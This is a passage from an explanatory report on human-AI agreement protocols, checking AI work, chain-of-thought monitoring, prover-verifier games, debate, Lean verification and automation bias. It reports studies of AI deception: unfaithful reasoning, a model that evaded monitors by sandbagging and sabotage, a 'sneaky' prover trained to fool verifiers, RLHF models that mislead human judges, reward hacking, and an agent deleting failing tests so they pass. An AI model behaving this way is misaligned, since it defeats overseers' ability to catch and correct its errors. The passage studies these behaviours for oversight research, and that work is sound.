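However, Collina and colleagues' program may need on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) conversations to become calibrated enough for the guarantee to hold, which is a billion at ε = δ = 0.1. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would need about 137,000 years. Ordinary patients are not chosen by an adversary, so a model would probably learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The partners also have to learn the outcome of each case, which may never happen when the question is whether a report is well written.

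The doctor also has to be calibrated, but she can't be given a correction program. If only the model is calibrated, its reply still improves on her last estimate wherever the two differ by more than ε, but she may undo the improvement in her next turn. Collina and colleagues did not test the protocol with people.

### Exchanging recommendations

Doctors often find it easier to say what they would do than to give a probability. In a second version of the protocol, each partner names only their preferred action, such as giving antibiotics now or waiting for an X-ray. They agree when each rates the other's suggestion as at most ε worse than their own. Calibration in this version requires each partner's private probabilities to be correct on average for every pair of suggestions. For example, on the days when the doctor suggests an X-ray and the model then suggests antibiotics, the model's probabilities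 must be right on average.

If the model then predicts that antibiotics are better by more than ε, they are better by more than ε on average. Each round of disagreement therefore raises the average value of the chosen action over all days by about εδ, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the partners agree within about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 at ε = δ = 0.1. This takes fewer rounds than agreeing on estimates because a disagreement about actions yields a gain of ε rather than ε². But the two figures are not directly comparable, since ε is a difference in probability for estimates and a loss of value for actions.

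Exchanging recommendations instead of probabilities has a greater advantage when there are many possible outcomes. If the partners exchanged probabilities for 20 different diseases, the bound would rise to 20,000 rounds, while the bound for recommendations would stay at 100. However, the model needs an accurate estimate of how much the doctor values each result of each action, which is the kind of information an agent in an assistance game has to learn. A model with a wrong estimate of how much she minds giving unnecessary antibiotics could have every probability right and still recommend the wrong treatment.

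### Partners who start from different beliefs

A person and an AI system have learned about the world in very different ways, so they may not share a prior. They may also never have worked together. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied this case in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025). The newest version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), revises the bounds.

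For one task and two partners, Nayebi's bound is on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world that matter to the task. If the task depends on twenty yes-or-no facts, D is 2²⁰, or about a million, and each further fact doubles it. At ε = δ = 0.1, the second term adds 10,000. That term is larger than Aaronson's 1,000 because Nayebi uses a result of Aaronson's that covers groups of any size.

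The partners first exchange estimates until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior, and then continue as Aaronson's partners do. The D in the bound comes from the first stage. While the partners disagree, one of them will eventually receive a message that surprises her and lets her distinguish between states that had looked the same. She can do this at most D − 1 times, because by then she can tell all the states apart. The bound stays the same if the partners say only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of giving exact numbers.

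Nayebi's general bound for M objectives and N partners, who may be people or AI systems, is on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. His examples of objectives include helpfulness, honesty and privacy. With five objectives and ten partners, the second term alone is more than 12 trillion messages at ε = δ = 0.1.

These are upper bounds, so they give a number of messages that is always enough. Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which show that in the hardest cases any method needs on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, even if the partners have unlimited computing power. For five objectives and ten partners that is about 1,700 bits, which would fit in a short text message. Because 1,700 bits is so much less than 12 trillion messages, much faster methods than his may exist.

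The general lower bound does not contain D. Nayebi proves that the number of bits must grow in proportion to D only for a restricted class of methods and at least two objectives. In these methods, the partners first find a common prior, as they do in his own procedure, and no single bit of a message can change anyone's beliefs very much. The bound is on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the partners' priors are. If one partner initially gives a yes-or-no fact a 60% chance and the other gives it 50%, their priors are 0.2 apart, since they differ by 0.1 on each answer. Two partners with two objectives, 20 yes-or-no facts and priors 0.1 apart would need about 840,000 bits. With priors 0.01 apart, they would need about 84,000, so starting with similar beliefs can greatly reduce communication.

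All these results assume that messages arrive exactly as sent and that calculation takes no time. Nayebi also considers partners with limited computing power who estimate each other's views by sampling and whose messages contain random noise. His bound on their time to agree grows exponentially with D. Even for two partners who already share a prior and have one task, with ε = δ = 0.5, the bound is a number of calculations about 19 trillion digits long.

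That number is an upper bound for a demanding method that requires partners to imitate perfect reasoners well enough to pass a statistical test, so it doesn't show that real partners would take so long. The theorem also treats noise and limited computing power together, so it doesn't show how much of the slowdown comes from noise.

Nayebi's result about rare events is more worrying. If two partners' beliefs differ only about something that happens once in a million cases, a sampling method may need about a million samples to find the difference. He concludes that "reward hacking", in which an agent exploits a gap between its score and what people want, is inevitable in large tasks. The mathematics shows that some rare cases will go unexamined, but not that an agent will exploit them. His advice to concentrate checks on the most dangerous cases is still sensible.

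### What the numbers mean for real work

The bounds for two partners come to the following numbers of messages or rounds:

| What the partners exchange | Bound | ε = δ = 0.1 | ε = δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates, with a shared prior or conversation calibration | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Recommendations, with the matching calibration | 1/(εδ) | 100 | 400 |
| Estimates, without a shared prior, about 20 yes-or-no facts | D + 1/(ε²δ²) | 1,059,000 | 1,209,000 |

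The partners in Collina and colleagues' model do not need a shared prior either, yet their bound does not depend on D. They can do without a shared prior because they learn the outcome after every conversation, and a long record of outcomes corrects both partners' estimates. Nayebi's partners have only each other's messages to learn from. Agreement still takes work with feedback, but most of that work moves from the current conversation to the many before it. This favours using an agent repeatedly for work whose results people can check, such as forecasting a shop's weekly sales.

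Few people would exchange even 100 messages with an agent about one decision, but these are worst cases. Nayebi argues that whatever is hard for perfect reasoners must be harder for real people and machines. That is true when both face the same problem, but his lower bounds come from problems he constructed to be hard, so ordinary work may be much easier. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, an informal account of the project, he says he wants lower bounds because nobody really knows how hard alignment is.

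Most real tasks also have a structure that partners can use. Nayebi pointed out in a June 2026 talk that D is usually exponentially large in practice. But suppose both partners believe that the 20 facts are independent, since a traveller's choice of seat, for example, probably has nothing to do with whether she needs a visa. Each partner's prior then consists of 20 probabilities instead of a million, and they can discuss the facts one at a time. Nayebi lists methods that use such structure as a priority for future research.

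People can exchange reasons as well as numbers. Anna could have told Ben that she found the leak on the 3rd. Exchanging estimates is most useful when the evidence is hard to put into words, like a patient's reaction to touch, or when there is too much of it to send.

Partners who exchange only numbers may also agree without learning anything. Suppose Anna and Ben each look at a different coin and estimate the chance that the two coins match. Each will say "a half" whatever the coins show, so they agree immediately, although either could have settled the question by telling the other "heads" or "tails". Collina and colleagues mention two papers from 2023 on when partners who agree have in effect pooled all their information. Even partners who pool everything can agree on something false if their shared prior is wrong.

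Agreement about goals doesn't make the goals good either, since an agent could agree perfectly with a user who wants to defraud her employer. Nayebi instead studies how many goals people and machines can agree on. He concludes that giving an AI "all human values" is intractable and that people should choose a small set. *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* similarly argues that training on human feedback cannot represent diverse values, resist attacks and remain computationally tractable all at once.

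Nayebi's conclusion depends on how many values there are, because his general lower bound rises only in proportion to the number of objectives. For one person and one AI system with a million objectives, the bound is about 13 million bits at ε = 0.1. That is about the size of a photograph, and computers can exchange it in a second. A person supplying half of it as ratings from 1 to 10, one every five seconds, would need almost four months without sleep. Agreement becomes impossible for computers too only if the number of values grows exponentially, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own objective, and Nayebi does not show that human values are like this.

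A small set of values may still be the better choice, because people's time is scarce. In follow-up work, Nayebi says he has found such a set for corrigibility, which lets people correct an AI system or switch it off. This set would let a user intervene when an agent chose the wrong flight, though it would not specify which flight she prefers.

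## Whether people can follow and check the machine's reasoning

A person has to notice that an agent is making a mistake before she can stop it. She may be able to do this even if the agent is better at the work than she is. Someone who has failed for an hour to solve a sudoku, for example, can check a friend's finished grid in two minutes by making sure that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, point out that many proposals for supervising very capable AI systems assume that judging work is easier than producing it.

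### Where checking is easier than doing

The assumption fits mathematics and programming best. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Programs can be even quicker to check, because a computer can run a set of tests in seconds. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A calendar program that passes a test for every day of 2026 may still fail on 29 February 2028.

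A proof in ordinary prose takes more work to check, because the reader has to supply the steps the writer skipped. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after experts commented, OpenAI thought at least five of the ten attempts were probably right but lost confidence in another it had believed correct.

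For much other work, checking is about as hard as doing. To judge a plan for entering a new market, a manager has to compare it with the alternatives, which is most of the work of making a plan. Nobody can check a forecast of a 30% chance of drought until the summer is over, and even then one dry summer is little evidence of whether 30% was right. A long report may contain 200 factual claims. Checking them at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours, and the reader still wouldn't know what the report had left out.

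### What a model's written reasoning reveals

A person who can't check an agent's result can try to check how the agent reached it. Current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use its earlier steps as a pupil uses scratch paper. A pupil multiplying 17 by 24 might write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408, and a teacher could see where any mistake was made.

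But the pupil may have copied 408 from her neighbour and made up the working afterwards. Her working would be legible, because the teacher could follow it, but not faithful, because it wouldn't show what led to the answer. A model's chain of thought can be unfaithful because a lot of the network's calculation never appears in the text, and because training that rewards only the final answer doesn't require the text to mention everything that influenced that answer.

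Whether this matters depends on what the person is checking. Kirchner and colleagues note that a legible solution lets a reader verify the answer, however the model found it. If every line of the multiplication is right, 408 is right, even if the pupil cheated. But a traveller whose agent recommends a hotel has no such proof. If the agent chose it because of an instruction hidden on the hotel's website, a sensible-sounding paragraph about the location would mislead her.

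Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured the faithfulness of models' reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the test may exaggerate the problem, since a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. A long calculation is harder to hide if the model can't do it without writing out the steps.

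In mid-2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. That fragility showed in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's "monitorability" had fallen relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Astra's system card, which defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. For example, an agent might make a program pass its tests by deleting the ones it fails. A monitor can catch this more easily if the agent writes "I'll remove the failing tests" than if it writes "I'll tidy up the test folder".

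The system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra also had much more control over what it wrote in its reasoning, scoring 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this control, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

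OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra behaved better overall, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The true improvement may be smaller, because a monitor that relies partly on written reasoning will also raise fewer flags when that reasoning reveals less.

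Reasoning may also move out of the text altogether. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, a design in which the network can pass its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. The experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

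### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can try to train models to write solutions that people can check. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) begins by showing what happens without such training. The researchers rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting the right answers to school mathematics problems. The model became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on those of a less trained one.

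The remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation. The verifier stands in for a person less capable than the machine she is checking. Ideally, the prover's solutions would all be correct and the verifier would accept them (completeness), and it would reject every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to deceive it (soundness).

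Each round of the game starts with training the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. If V₁ is the score of a correct solution and V₂ that of an incorrect one, training raises 1/(1 + e^(V₂ − V₁)), the probability that the verifier assigns to the right ranking. When the correct solution scores two points higher, this probability is 88%.

The prover then learns by trial and error in one of two roles, picked at random. The helpful role is to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and the "sneaky" role is to convince it with incorrect ones. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average for solutions to that problem in the same role. If V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ when the solution suits the role and −V′ when it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1, so the prover has to be convincing to get a positive reward. The researchers then add the new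 solutions to the verifier's training material and begin another round. The next verifier learns from the tricks that fooled the last one, so the prover has to find subtler ones.

In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. An early solution from the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 9 × 5 as 36. By the third round, the sneaky prover multiplied Aliya's age by 5, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication was now right, so a reader could find the mistake only by checking the solution against the question.

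Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, they could check its work as well as the original model's. But its accuracy had improved only half as much as that of the model trained solely on right answers, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The training also made the sneaky solutions more convincing, since people judged them less accurately from round to round, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

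The size of the gap between prover and verifier mattered too. When the verifier was another ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a judge can be too weak to verify anything, though they may just have chosen poor settings. If they are right, that would be a problem for people who supervise machines far more capable than themselves. The method also needs problems with known answers, so it can't be applied directly to the market plan or the drought forecast.

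Training a model on people's approval can make its wrong answers harder for people to catch. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using programming problems and questions about long stories. People had only a few minutes to judge each answer. After the training, they approved of more answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the story questions and 18 for the programming problems.

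Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding only correct answers. The model got more answers right, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the story questions, its explanations were so unconvincing that people often said they were unsure. A reward for approval encourages persuasion even when the answer is wrong, and a reward for correctness doesn't encourage clear explanations. The prover–verifier game combines the two rewards and uses the sneaky prover to teach the verifier not to rely on persuasiveness alone. When Kirchner and colleagues removed the roles and rewarded only a high score from the verifier, the prover also came to write convincing wrong answers.

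All of these were models of the GPT-4 era or earlier, but later work has kept the basic idea. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a 2026 follow-up, one model learns only to solve problems, and a second "translator" model rewrites its solution in a form that a weaker system can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar, partly because pressure on a model's own chain of thought might teach it to hide its intentions. Decoupling should reduce the legibility tax, but the reader then checks a text written after the problem has been solved. That is enough for checking whether a mathematical solution is valid, but not for telling the traveller why her agent chose the hotel.

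### Machine critics and debate

Another model, called a critic, can also help a person check work by pointing out possible flaws, so that the person only has to judge each reported flaw. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic to review code. On mistakes that a model had made naturally, people preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

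In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Supporters of debate hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws. In the first experiment with people, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that reading a short debate did not help people with limited time to answer hard questions about a story. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people argue at greater length. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), language models argued and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who heard no arguments.

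The results of these experiments are weaker evidence about very capable machines than they appear. Kirchner and colleagues observe that most of the experiments used the same collection of stories, which the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program had verified. The judges therefore lacked information, which a quotation can supply, but they could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story. A person judging two models' arguments about advanced mathematics may not understand them even with access to all the material.

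In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to real disputes. People judged contested claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI systems argued opposite sides than after consulting a single system. These people could follow the arguments, but when a judge can't follow the work, a critic may leave her with two machines that disagree and no way to choose between them.

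### Formal proof as an interface

Formal proof deals with this problem by replacing the judge with a simple program. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the writer states a theorem and every step of its proof in exact terms, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how well they argue. The person has to check only that the theorem, including the definitions it uses, matches what she meant. She doesn't have to follow the steps, however many there are.

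That remaining check is easy to underestimate. Suppose someone wants a proof that a program sorts lists, and states the requirement as "the output is always in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does. The user forgot to add that the output must contain the same items as the input.

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this check when they can't read Lean. Their system takes a student's proof in ordinary language, typed or photographed, and translates each step into Lean. It tries to prove the step, then translates the Lean version back into ordinary language so that the student can see whether it matches what she meant. The part that translates back never sees the student's words, so it can't simply repeat them. They tested LeanSide in two-hour sessions with 23 students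 from a university linear algebra course, none of whom could have written a Lean proof unaided.

The students produced 137 proofs, of which experts judged 56 to be fully correct. LeanSide wrongly reported an error in 11 of these 56 and called another four incomplete, mainly because it failed to find a formal proof of a true step. It rarely made the opposite mistake of accepting an error. Among the steps it translated faithfully, it accepted only one wrong step, which it had wrongly classified as a restatement of a known fact and so had not checked.

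Translation was the less reliable part. LeanSide changed the meaning of only 18 of the 1,038 correct steps, but of 22 of the 117 wrong ones. If a student left out a small but necessary symbol, for example, Lean would not accept the statement, and the language model doing the translation often repaired it silently. LeanSide could then prove the repaired step and mark it green, leaving the student unaware of her mistake.

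Students noticed most of the mistranslated steps, agreeing with the experts on 83% of them. Several discovered their own error when they saw that LeanSide's version differed from theirs. In three cases a student missed the change, usually because she was focused on the green mark. But the researchers asked the students after each round of feedback whether every translation was faithful, and people working alone would probably check less often.

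A green mark could also be correct but uninformative. One student read the comments in the Lean code and found that a step had passed only because both sides of the equation were zero, not for the reason he had in mind. When a step failed, the explanation was often too detailed to help. Experts thought 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps explained the mistake as a human colleague would. Students' confidence rose most after they confirmed that each verified step meant what they intended, and much less when they first saw that the whole proof had passed.

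### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read them all.

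About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A referee can skip the argument in these and concentrate on the statement, but mathematicians have to read the arguments for the other results themselves. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Lean's kernel would have rejected an argument that depended on such a sign error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but worries about serious errors in the unverified ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de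 IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

A Lean proof also can't show that a theorem is new or worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Judging novelty can also require specialists. Scientific American describes an earlier Astra result whose key step turned out to combine ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

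Many of the manuscripts were also hard to read, which suggests that the legibility problem Kirchner and colleagues found in school mathematics persists. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a referee. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol to review one of the most prominent results, and its review described the result as a serious hallucination, according to Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. A damning review from one OpenAI model doesn't prove that another's result is wrong, so a reader still needs an expert or a Lean proof to determine whether it is correct.

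Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study about releasing the manuscripts. The group insists that machine-made arguments still need human understanding and collective checking. How much a person needs to understand depends on their purpose. An engineer who only wants to use a theorem can rely on its Lean proof, but a mathematician who wants to extend the method has to be able to follow it.

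Formal checking can also be useful outside mathematics, wherever someone can write down the rules. Guo and colleagues suggest a system that would check whether each step in a taxpayer's reasoning follows from the tax code. A booking agent could prove that a fare was under $400 and that it had charged the company's account, but not that the flight was convenient until the user had defined "convenient" precisely.

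## How people decide when to rely on an AI

Most of what agents produce comes without a proof, and nobody has time to check all of it, so users have to decide which results to check and which to accept before they know whether the agent was right. For example, a traveller whose agent has planned a two-week trip might check the flights, accept the hotels and ignore the restaurant list.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

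*Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, distinguishes three things that people call "trust" in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is an act, such as sending a letter that an AI drafted. Trustworthiness is how well the machine does the job. Someone who is frightened of lifts but takes one to the 30th floor relies on it without trusting it, and her fear doesn't affect how safe it is.

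How much people trust an AI agent also doesn't always match how much they rely on it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals analyse data with an AI agent. The designer who trusted AI least still handed most of the work to the agent because she didn't know how to do it herself. A data scientist who trusted AI a good deal steered the agent closely because the data were new to him. Surveys of trust in AI may therefore be a poor measure of reliance on it.

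Lee and See argued that a person's trust in a system should match how trustworthy it is for each kind of task. For example, a driver can reasonably trust her satnav on motorways and doubt it on a new housing estate.

### Scoring reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose an agent recommends whether to approve each of 100 expense claims, and an accountant makes the final decisions:

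| | She follows the AI | She overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 claims) | 72: appropriate reliance | 8: under-reliance |
| AI wrong (20 claims) | 14: over-reliance | 6: appropriate override |

Her over-reliance rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and her under-reliance rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Researchers need both rates because the share of recommendations she follows doesn't show how many mistakes she misses. She follows 86% of the recommendations, close to the 80% that are right, but catches fewer than a third of the agent's mistakes.

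People can also agree with a wrong recommendation without relying on it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced possible diagnoses during every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it, and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Many of the matches were therefore probably mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. Only the 17-percentage-point difference suggests over-reliance, and it was not statistically significant.

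Overall, doctors who could see the assistant included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% without it, though at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Other researchers distinguish reliance on the AI from coincidental agreement by recording each person's answer before she sees the AI's.

The table also counts some sensible decisions as errors. If an AI is right 95% of the time and its user cannot tell which answers are wrong, her best policy may be to follow it every time, even though that gives her an over-reliance rate of 100%. That rate is a sign of poor judgement only if she could have spotted the mistakes.

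### Following wrong advice

Radiologists can usually check for an AI's mistakes by looking at the scan. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast scans, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

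In one study, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it.

The figures probably overstate what would happen in a hospital. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI system, they were wrong unusually often, and the radiologists had just seen ten correct ones in a row. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so some of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than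 they were without advice.

Wrong AI advice can affect what people look at as well as what they conclude. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when an AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. In those cases they looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so they were less likely to see the evidence against the AI's suggestion.

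Experience offers some protection against an AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without the AI, but its false alarms reduced that number to seven. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without the AI.

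Language agents give reasons along with their suggestions, which might make their mistakes easier to catch. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that searches the medical literature before it proposes a diagnosis. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders alone, then reviewed them with the agent's output. The agent's first choice was right in 47 cases. The reported percentages imply that each doctor ended up right on 37 to 43 of these 47, but on no more than three of the 35 that the agent got wrong.

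Many of those 35 cases may have been too hard for the doctors anyway, and every doctor corrected more mistakes than the agent introduced. Still, some doctors gave up a correct diagnosis for the agent's wrong one. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a reassuring result from real clinics. In a randomised trial of a chatbot that helps prepare patients' visits to specialists, there was no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

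### Abandoning good advice

People can also rely on a machine too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), using forecasting tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. Some participants first saw how accurate a statistical model's forecasts were. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it forecast more accurately than the person. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

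Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail beforehand, so this finding and the earlier one, that people avoid algorithms after seeing them fail, can both be true.

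In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of error among people who often saw AI agents fail. They ran two quiz tournaments, in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents. On some questions, any player or AI could buzz in, and a wrong answer ended the team's chance to answer. A team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. On other questions, the team agreed on its own answer, saw two AIs' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

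In one quiz game, an AI heard the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and buzzed in with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. Muting was usually sensible, though it looks like algorithm aversion. The AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes and the people on 20.0%, and Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. With hindsight, 73% of the decisions to mute came too late and 18% came too early. The early ones came about ten questions too soon in a game of 20, so those teams lost the AI's help for about half the game.

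Gor and colleagues found that teams made few errors of either kind when they could read the AIs' answers before deciding. Teams that started with a right answer switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time, and teams that started with a wrong answer missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right one. But when one of the two AIs agreed with the team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5% of these chances, apparently because they took the agreement as confirmation.

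So algorithm aversion may persist mainly where people have to let an AI act before they can see what it will do. The same players adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time when they had no answer of their own or doubted the one they had. But the quiz is a special case, because question writers deliberately targeted the weaknesses of AI systems, and the agents used older models such as GPT-4.1 and answered only 30% to 80% of questions correctly.

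### Why capable agents are harder to judge

People expect skills to go together in a machine as they do in a person. One question in the tournament asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. Boron is number 5 and fluorine 9, so the answer is number 7, nitrogen. An AI nicknamed RodeRunner reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. Anyone who knows that much chemistry can find the midpoint of 5 and 9, so a teammate would have little reason to check the AI's answer.

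In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected people's judgements of how a model that had answered one question would do on another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a strong answer on one topic made people too confident about others. The models tested are now old, but the same thing could happen with any agent whose pattern of strengths differs from a person's.

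People who explain something clearly usually understand it, so good writing can also mislead people about an AI's competence. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations. The features that best predicted a right answer were an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. People's choices depended more on surface features, such as quotations or words repeated from the question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

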